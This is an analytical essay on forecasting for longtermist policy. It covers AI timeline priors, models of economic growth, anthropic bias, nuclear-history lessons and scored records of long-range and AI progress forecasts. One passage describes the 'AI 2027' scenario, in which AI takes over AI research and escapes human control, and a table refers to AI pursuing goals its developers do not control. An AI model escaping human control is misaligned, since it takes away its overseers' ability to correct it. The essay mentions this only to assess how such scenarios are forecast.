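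Researchers have been trying to build AGI since a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed trial, the chance of success next year is 1/72. The chance of failing in all of the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × ... × 80/81. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/81, or about 12 percent. After n failed trials, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

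But a year in the 1960s, when few people worked on AI, may deserve less weight than a year now. Suppose instead that a trial is a fixed amount of research, and that researchers will do as much in the next decade as in all the years since 1956. This happens if research effort grows by about 7 percent a year. Then m equals n, and the chance is n/(2n + 1), or almost 50 percent. The forecaster now thinks AGI is four times as likely, without having learned anything new about AI.

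Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair this method for Open Philanthropy. Davidson counted 64 failed years up to 2020, and Laplace's rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But the same rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and 91 percent within ten. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected these odds.

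Davidson therefore replaced the 50 percent chance of success on the first trial with a smaller one, 1/N. The chance of success in the next m trials then becomes m/(N + n + m − 1), which is Laplace's formula when N is 2. When each trial is a calendar year, Davidson preferred a first-trial chance of 1/300, which lowers the estimate for 2036 from 20 percent to 4 percent (16/379).

The choice of N now matters most, and Davidson based it on four reference classes. In a list of 11 scientific fields that achieved an ambitious goal, the median time to success was 75 years, though the list leaves out fields that failed. Technologies that transform work and society have been very rare, which suggests a chance below 1/130 a year. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. Davidson also looked at other technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020,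 as a check against predicting an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson considered all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

Davidson's central estimate for 2036 still varied with the unit, from 4 percent for calendar years to 8 percent for growth in total research effort and 15 percent for growth in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Davidson's overall estimate was 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. The figure for computing power depended on a forecast that developers would spend between $100 million and $100 billion on the largest training run by 2036. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so developers reached the low end of that range 13 years early.

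One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's method, objected that talking about a "first trial" of AGI makes no sense. Davidson had answered a similar objection in his report. He wrote that the trials are a convenient way to spread probability over how much work AGI might need, and that models with several steps gave similar results after a few decades.

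A more serious limitation is that the method ignores how close researchers are to AGI. In 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. It now gives 12 percent, because six more years have passed without AGI. In those years AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but the rule counts only six failures. Davidson left out such evidence on purpose, intending the result as a starting point for people to adjust.

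The report shows that 64 years of failure are weak evidence about the next 16. If the chance of success was 1/300 at the start, the failures reduce it only to 1/364. Someone who gave AGI less than a 5 percent chance by 2036 must therefore have had reasons other than those failures, such as a belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Two centuries or ten millennia

The length of the record can matter as much as the choice of reference class. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, through electrification, two world wars and the arrival of computers. A forecaster who studies only this period would expect AI to keep growth near that rate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes the usual reasoning that growth in the world economy should settle at 2.5 percent a year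 or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up.

Roodman's data on world output since 10,000 BCE suggest instead that growth has accelerated. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas early doublings probably took thousands of years. Roodman modeled the growth rate as s × y^B, where y is output and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the one before. If one doubling took 20 years, the next would take less than 14, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over 60 years.

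The fitted model, which includes random shocks, reaches infinite output in about 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman does not believe this will happen. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) instead interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. Growth might surge again, most plausibly because of AI, or output might collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, output crashed instead of exploding.

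In the theory behind the curve, growth accelerates because people invest part of what they produce in the inputs to further production. Suppose an economy has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If workers, machines and skills double, output doubles, and if technology doubles too, output doubles again to 4. People can then invest four times as much, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Economists usually avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of output. Roodman concludes that acceleration is easier to explain than the steady growth of the last two centuries.

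*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the same history into separate periods of steady growth. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and industry is moving towards a doubling every six years. Growth in each period was over a hundred times faster than in the one before. Another speedup of this size would make the economy double every one to two weeks.

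This forecast is based on very few transitions. Only two, the shifts to farming and to industry, fall within human history, and Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier case. When Hanson combined the periods differently, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. Hanson's preferred model also implied that if the industrial mode lasted as many doublings as either of the two previous modes, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996.

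Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that anyone knows enough about ancient economies to choose between such curves. The economist Michael Kremer found in a classic 1993 paper that growth had accelerated with population for a very long time. Garfinkel traced the paper's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single jump explains this at least as well as a trend building over ten thousand years.

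Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that unreliable data weaken both stories. Nearly everyone gets the idea of a few sudden jumps from the same uncertain history, and a model with several separate periods can fit almost any data. Roodman added, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, that people cannot say which curve fits better until they specify what kind of errors they expect. If a curve misses in the same direction for decades, the misses are probably not just chance.

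Roodman's own model fails this test in places. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than the model predicts from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts. Roodman accepts that growth may have come in bursts. A much less accurate forecast of this kind dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky still considers the long record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

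An explanation of why the acceleration stopped would be more useful than a better curve. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth offers an explanation. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more workers. Davidson adds in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the most plausible models therefore predict no acceleration since about 1880.

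On this account, the 200-year and 12,000-year records are both informative. If AI can replace human researchers, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a richer economy could again buy more workers, and the older pattern might return. A forecaster can then examine whether AI really replaces people, which can't be determined from ancient data, instead of arguing about which record is the right length.

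### When a good record misleads

The change in family size shows how a regular pattern can disappear when the conditions that produced it change. The economist Robert Lucas made a version of this argument in 1976. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so some economists advised governments to accept more inflation to get more jobs. But once people expected higher prices, they built them into wages and contracts, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas concluded that past data cannot show what a new policy will do if people change their behavior in response to it.

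The Lucas critique applies to technologies with good safety records. Few approved medicines turn out to be very dangerous, partly because regulators make companies test them first. For the class of consumer products, Freitas-Groff's figures include the share of medicines withdrawn after going on sale, which excludes medicines that failed their trials. A minister who used that low rate as a reason not to test AI would be giving up the testing that helped keep the rate low.

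Davidson's figure of a 1/170 chance per year of solving a mathematical conjecture was based on human mathematicians. Since the AI proofs of autumn 2026, it is no longer a sound basis for predicting how many conjectures will be solved next year. A record of bad outcomes can also mislead when circumstances differ. Freitas-Groff thinks that comparing humans facing AI with other species that faced humans may be too pessimistic, because people can design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence over human evolution.

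Extinction creates a further problem, because nobody survives to record it. Anyone who estimates the risk must belong to a species that has survived, however dangerous its history was. This makes it harder to infer from humanity's survival that the natural risk is low. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, but any survivors would still see a past without extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that people will therefore tend to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

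Other philosophers doubt that survival is such poor evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record lacks the bias Ćirković and others describe.

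Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence that its past technologies were fairly safe, partly because they disagree about which of two cases fits humanity. In the first case, 100 civilisations face a technology that destroys nine in ten of them, and another 100 face one that destroys one in ten. Ten civilisations survive the more dangerous technology and 90 survive the safer one, so a survivor that does not know which it faced should be 90 percent confident that it was the safer one. In the second case, there is only one civilisation, and it reasons from the fact that it exists. It would have found itself alive whichever technology it had faced, so its survival is not evidence that the technology was the safer one.

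The answer matters less for inventions. Freitas-Groff notes that recent dangers such as nuclear war and synthetic biology have not existed long enough to create much of this bias. The record is still weak, because it is short. Freitas-Groff grouped the inventions that might once have seemed capable of ending humanity and found only about nine distinct kinds. Even if each kind had a 40 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity would survive all nine about 1 percent of the time (0.6^9). A much lower risk is far more likely, but surviving nine kinds of invention cannot show that a tenth is safe.

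The way of counting past inventions also remains arbitrary. Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record, so n harmless inventions give a risk of 1/(2n + 2). Counting nine kinds of invention gives a risk of 5 percent, but counting about 80 separate inventions gives 0.6 percent.

### What nuclear weapons can teach

A single past case can show how something happened, though it cannot provide a base rate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is useful throughout the economy, hard to detect, and developed mostly by private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still supply useful concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious policies.

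The difficulty of keeping atomic research secret is one of the clearest warnings for AI. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best. Later, Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, infers that an AI developer should not postpone safety work until it is about to build a very powerful system, because rivals would probably learn its main ideas and stay close behind, leaving little time for safety. This lesson holds as long as the ideas are valuable, many people know them and rivals want them, whether or not AI resembles a bomb.

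In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. According to one analysis in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same analysis holds that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. A government that proposes an AI treaty while it leads the field should therefore expect its rivals to suspect its motives. Historians also note that for a few years powerful people seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb, so a proposal that sounds unrealistic now might be taken seriously after a shock.

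Differences between a past event and AI can also be informative. Researchers who compare AI with the nuclear arms race mostly conclude that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because countries want AI for many purposes besides weapons. One group built a model that combines the logic of arms races and patent races. In this model, safety work can sometimes increase danger because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner.

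The review cannot show how often the nuclear analogy misleads people, because Hatz selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. Researchers who found nothing useful in that history would not appear. There has also been only one nuclear age, and people who study it can disagree about which of its features mattered. The lesson about secrecy is fairly strong because historians can trace how the secrets leaked. The claim that mutual vulnerability made the treaty possible is weaker because nobody can rerun the Cold War without that vulnerability.

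### A test for precedents

Because Flyvbjerg had data on 258 transport projects, he could measure cost overruns without knowing exactly what caused each one. There have been only a few industrial revolutions. With so few cases, a precedent is useful only if someone can identify the mechanism that produced the outcome, explain why it should also operate with AI, and say what would stop it from working.

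| Precedent | Shared mechanism | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | Firms gain little until they reorganise | AI makes reorganising much faster or unnecessary |
| Humans and large animals | A more capable species takes resources without regard for others | Developers reliably control what AI systems aim for |
| Ten millennia of faster growth | Output pays for more workers, who have more ideas | Some essential input, such as slow experiments, cannot grow |
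| Leaks from the Manhattan Project | Rivals badly want ideas that many people know | One developer makes an advance that nobody else can learn or repeat |
| The safety of approved medicines | Regulators require tests before sale | AI companies release systems without comparable tests |

The test lets people who disagree about whether AI is "a technology" or "a new species" look for evidence even if they never agree on a label. They can study whether developers control the goals of the systems they build and watch for the signs in the last column.

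The test also helps identify precedents that have little content. The claim that major inventions have turned out well doesn't include a mechanism, because vaccines, dynamite and the printing press turned out as they did for different reasons. A minister who wants to rely on that record has to say which inventions are relevant and what made them safe, then check whether the same is true of AI.

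## How accurate extrapolation and long-range forecasts have been

A precedent can have a convincing mechanism and still lead to a bad forecast, so a government should also check how accurate past forecasts have been. The transport planners who underestimated costs for 70 years were judging their own projects, and people are more easily biased about their own projects than about world events. Researchers have many forecasts of world events about a year ahead, a few small studies of forecasts over 10 to 25 years, and hardly any forecasts beyond 25 years that anyone can score.

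### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is best known for comparing political experts' forecasts with what happened over the next few years. In 1988 and 1997, he also asked a few participants to make forecasts 25 years ahead. The last of these could be checked in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

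Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For each of 21 candidates, such as Pakistan, Sweden or a terrorist group, they estimated the chance that it would openly declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. They spent about a minute on each country and gave their estimates in steps of 10 percentage points.

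Tetlock wanted questions that were neither hopeless, such as who will be the American president in 25 years, nor trivial, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. Borders and nuclear arsenals suited this purpose because they change slowly, for reasons that specialists study.

Tetlock and his colleagues measured forecasting accuracy with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (f − x)². A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. They compared people's forecasts with those of two simple rules: one that always predicts no change, and one that gives every case the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

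| Average Brier score at 25 years (lower is better) | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Giving every case the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years an average probability of 72 percent of doing so, and gave countries that did not an average of 9 percent. Non-specialists gave 52 and 13 percent. When specialists thought a declaration more likely than not, they were wrong in 23 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists, so they were not simply predicting declarations for every country.

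Specialists in borders and secession did no better than non-specialists. They assigned an average probability of 37 percent to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the 41 percent that non-specialists assigned. Errors also grew about two and a half times faster as forecasts reached further ahead than they did for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on engineering, which people understand much better than the politics of breaking up a state. If they are right, forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do may be more accurate than forecasts of how governments and societies will respond. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the scores.

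The study is also very small. Only four of the 1988 participants were proliferation specialists. Three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for every nuclear declaration, and two of them count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both 1988 and 1997. A specialist who knew in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to testing, as both did in 1998, had a large advantage. The researchers acknowledge that they picked easy questions in a calm period of history. The study shows that some people can forecast some slow changes over 25 years, which certain skeptics had called impossible, but it did not test forecasts of sudden breaks.

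The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show how much such a ranking can depend on luck. Proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent, and the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the specialists' average score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

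For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40 and 42 percent. The specialists' answers are consistent with each other, since a constant risk of 5 percent per decade adds up to 40 percent over a century (1 − 0.95^10). A constant risk of 13 percent per decade would add up to 75 percent, so the non-specialists must have expected the risk to fall or misjudged how quickly small risks accumulate. Knowing which group forecast better up to 2022 doesn't help anyone choose between their estimates for 2097, because those estimates hardly differ.

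### Scoring the futurists

To help guide Open Philanthropy's grants, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* He found very little that he could learn from.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might include a chess program or a program that can only pass IQ tests. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370).

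Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but terrible for someone who claimed 90 percent. There was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so a long list of correct predictions might only mean that the questions were easy. And forecasters had little reason to try hard, because even in the most famous studies nobody involved seems to have checked the results. Because of these gaps, we can't tell from the old record whether long-range forecasting works.

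Holden Karnofsky and the programmer Dan Luu both tried to learn from that record anyway. Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right, and chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research group Arb went through their essays and interviews, leaving out the fiction, and Karnofsky reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Among predictions at least 30 years ahead that Arb could judge right or wrong, Asimov got 44 percent right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent.

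Asimov wrote in 1964 that people in 2014 would use telephone screens to study documents and read from books. He also thought ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found the successes impressive enough to call the overall record fine. But most of the predictions had no date, so Arb often had to assume one, and someone had to judge how surprising each prediction would have been when it was made.

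Luu (2022) started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one had a poor record. Luu rated 3 percent of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions as accurate, 7 percent of Kurzweil's and 10 percent of the business writer Patrick Dixon's. In Luu's view, most of them applied one or two big ideas to every subject and never seriously examined their past mistakes. People who did better, such as the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subject in depth. But Luu admits to recalling these successes from memory, so the essay's evidence about which methods work is much weaker than its evidence about which fail.

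Assessments of Kurzweil's accuracy cover different predictions, but they all depend heavily on how generously the scorer reads vague wording. According to Luu, Kurzweil has claimed 86 percent accuracy, but Luu checked a Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited for this figure and found 7 percent. Karnofsky cites two assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, while for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

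One of Kurzweil's clearer failures was his forecast of life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that it was then rising by about 0.2 years every year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that this growth was steady or slowing rather than accelerating.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about the record partly because they want to use it for different purposes. Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI are worth taking seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's, with a roughly even chance of being right. Luu thinks some longtermist writing shares the futurists' habit of rounding up to fit a favourite trend, and therefore trusts that writing less. A minister could accept both points, since a forecast with a 40 percent chance of being right may justify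 hiring evaluators but not banning a technology.

### Two curves that stopped fitting

In *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, the economists Granger and Jeon (2007) call forecasting 30 years ahead difficult but not impossible. They expect simple straight-line and exponential trends to dominate such forecasts, but warn that these trends will certainly break at some unknown point, after which the forecasts will be unsatisfactory.

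In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams* (1907), the American historian Henry Adams estimated that the power people obtained from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He wrote that, at that rate of progress, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have multiplied the world's power by 1,024, but energy use grew roughly ten- to twentyfold over the century. Adams was right that it would keep growing, but his rate overestimated the growth by a factor of at least 50.

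Two years later Adams proposed a more ambitious law, in which the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, a span of 300 years. The electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next phase about four, which would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams added that if the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the end would come in about 2025.

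The rule's results also depend on the unit of time, which no pattern in history could do. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so an electrical phase calculated in months would last five years instead of 17. And "the limit of its possibilities" is so vague that an admirer could claim the later date as a success.

Modis made the opposite mistake in 2005 when he forecast that internet use would level off at around 72 percent. An S-curve rises fastest at half its final height, so a forecaster who thinks growth was fastest at 36 percent will put the ceiling at 72. About two thirds of Americans were already online, and the share stayed within a few points of Modis's ceiling for roughly the next five years. Then smartphones and cheaper connections changed the product his curve was based on, and the share rose again as people who had never wanted a computer at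 home came online. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to AI's test scores could also set the ceiling too low if developers find a new method.

The economists Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West tested long-range forecasts on 136 series, covering ten economic variables, such as inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. The blogger himaginary (2026) quotes their summary in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They gave six simple statistical models only the data available up to some past year and compared the forecasts with what followed. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, outcomes fall within a stated 90 percent range about 90 percent of the time. The best forecasts were well calibrated up to 25 years ahead, but none were at 50 years.

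A forecast can be well calibrated but imprecise. For series that drift over time, one model that worked at 25 years was a random walk, in which the forecast is the latest value and the likely error grows with the square root of the time elapsed. If a rate typically moves by 2 points in a year, the typical error after 25 years is 10 points. Such a forecast is reliable because its range of likely outcomes is wide. Testing it at 50 years is much harder, since a record of about 150 years contains only three separate periods of that length.

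### How much to discount a distant forecast

The economists David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt wrote "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay by a reader who has modeled the spread of solar power in rural Nigeria, Bernard and Vivalt stress how much is missing from the data and how small changes can have disproportionate effects.

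Bernard also tried to measure how quickly forecasts get worse as the time horizon lengthens, in a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He used eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash transfers in Colombia and deworming in Kenya. He fitted a statistical model to other data to estimate how people's early outcomes relate to their later ones, then used it to predict each trial's later results from its early ones, from 1 to 20 years ahead.

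Forecasters may choose easier questions when they look further ahead, which would make long-range forecasting seem better than it is. Bernard avoided this problem by comparing forecasts of the same result made at different times. For example, a forecast of deworming's effect on income after ten years might use two years of data or six. He found that the error grew slowly, and roughly in a straight line, as forecasts looked further ahead.

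He then calculated how much such a forecast should change someone's mind. If a person initially expects a programme's effect to be around zero, with variance V, and the forecast has error variance N, they should multiply the forecast by V / (V + N). A forecast of 100 units of benefit becomes an estimate of 50 if N equals V, and 10 if N is nine times V.

Bernard extended the straight line and calculated that a forecast would keep 10 percent of its value after 561 years and 1 percent after 6,168. (The study's introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years instead.) By the same formula, a forecast for 100 years from now would keep 38 percent of its value on the shorter figures and 64 percent on the longer ones. A very large benefit could still be large after this substantial discount.

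The calculation extrapolates from 20 years of data to more than five centuries, and Bernard warns that a slightly curved line would give very different answers. The trials are also an unusually favourable case for forecasting, because the model used each programme's early results and records of other people whose later lives were known. Nobody has either kind of data for a law on transformative AI. The calculation covers only how well people can forecast an effect, not how long the effect is likely to last, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney has modeled.

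### Forecasts of AI since 2022

Forecasts of AI progress cover much shorter periods, but they are precise enough to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers answered many short-term questions as well as questions about extinction. The institute scored the first results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

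Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. On three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the scores that AI reached a 7 to 20 percent chance, and the experts a 21 to 44 percent chance. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

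*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* raises two doubts about the tournament's design. First, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, so their estimates of extinction risk may not represent those of experts in general. Second, the long-range questions will not resolve for decades, so the organisers judged those answers partly by how well participants predicted each other's views, a skill that does not guarantee accuracy about the future.

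Epoch AI compared results for 2025 with the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of that year. The participants were unusually confident about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
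| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Where the table gives two starting levels, OpenAI's o3 model raised the score while people were still answering.)

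The typical forecast was almost exactly right for mathematics and somewhat too high for software. The largest error on a benchmark was for cybersecurity, where some participants had not extended the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract regulators. OpenAI raised its rating of the danger of biological, chemical and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which participants had given only a 30 percent chance.

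Revenue was nearly double the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants an outdated starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most people, but he had predicted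 that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September. FrontierMath has several levels of difficulty, so these figures may not be comparable with those in Epoch AI's survey.

### Trends, caution and scenarios

Forecasters who extended recent trends were most accurate on benchmarks. Their errors were mostly small, and their misses were usually too low. Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizons, which also started from a trend, looked too low within two months. Extrapolations of revenue were less accurate because they were fitted to past growth, and growth then sped up.

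A general reluctance to expect change did much worse. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions, where the usual answer is that nothing dramatic happens within a few months. Expecting little change also works over longer periods for things that seldom change. In Tetlock's study, always predicting no change did as well as the specialists on nuclear weapons over the first five years and fell behind only later. But AI benchmark scores have improved every year, so predicting little change went against their base rate, even though it may have felt cautious.

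Detailed scenarios are harder to score because they describe a chain of events. AI Digest's survey was partly meant to track the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research, improves very quickly and escapes human control. Good forecasts of benchmark scores support the first step of that chain, but the later steps have to happen too, which readers can easily forget when the first comes true. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has about a 33 percent chance (0.8^5).

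The older, detailed predictions in *The Year 2000* (1967), by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were also overconfident. Karnofsky cites an assessment that judged about 45 percent of them accurate, while Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as having been 90 to 95 percent confident. Readers who knew how to discount that confidence could still have learned something from the book.

| Method | Benchmarks | AI companies' revenue | Effects on the whole economy |
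|---|---|---|---|
| Extending recent trends | Mostly close over one year, more often too low than too high | Far too low in 2025 | Not scored |
| Expecting little change | Much too low | Too low | Not scored |
| Detailed scenarios | Only their early steps tested | Not scored separately | Not scored |

The empty last column matters most to a government. Epoch AI's comparison had no question about economic growth or jobs, and revenue is a poor substitute. It measures what customers pay AI companies, even when those customers are only experimenting, and $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of annual US economic output. AI Digest's participants overestimated how worried the public would become, so in at least one case optimistic forecasts of the technology accompanied a poor forecast of society's reaction.

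### Forecasting to 2050

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Half of AI Digest's participants expected a harder milestone by 2030, one that seems to include physical work, so the definitions can't explain why their median forecast was about two decades earlier. The surveys reached different people, and those who follow a newsletter about AI progress probably expect more progress than most people do.

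Experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI on recent questions, so a minister has some reason to assume earlier dates than they forecast, though perhaps only moderately earlier. If an expert in 2026 expects the milestone in 2050 and progress is twice as fast as the expert thinks, the milestone would arrive in 2038, still eight years after 2030. This calculation also assumes that experts underestimate AI's progress in legal and accounting work as much as they underestimated its progress on test scores, which nobody has measured.

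The run of low forecasts is also weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the errors may share a cause. A better training method, for example, can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together. Four unbiased and independent forecasts would have a 1 in 16 chance of all being too low, but four errors with the same cause are closer to one observation than to four. The most extreme forecasts were not the most accurate, since Todd found that company leaders had expected slightly too much. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at forecasting the next year than those who expected them later.

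It is hard to tell from a short record which of two long-term forecasts is better, even when they are very different. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2 percent a year and another expects 3 percent. After two years, their forecasts of total output differ by about 2 percent, which a recession or a revision of the statistics could hide. After 50 years, they differ by 63 percent. This example assumes that each growth rate stays constant, although Granger and Jeon expect long trends to break.

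Tetlock and his colleagues propose a way to learn more from the evidence that arrives in time. People who disagree would choose questions together, and each side would state beforehand the probability it gives each result. Suppose one camp gives a result a 50 percent chance and the other gives it 10 percent. If that result occurs, a minister who had trusted both camps equally should put about 83 percent on the first camp's view (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1)). The camps in the AI debate could do this now for economic growth and employment, which would provide the first results before the early 2030s.

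## Whether present choices have lasting and predictable effects

An accurate forecast is of little use if later events undo what people did because of it. Suppose a parliament passes a good law on AI in 2027. A later parliament may repeal it, or a war may destroy the state that enforces it. Or other countries may persuade everyone to adopt the same rule by 2040, after which the early start no longer matters. The argument for strong longtermism requires that some present choices have effects that no such event will undo or make irrelevant for a very long time, and that people can tell which choices these are.

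### How quickly an effect fades

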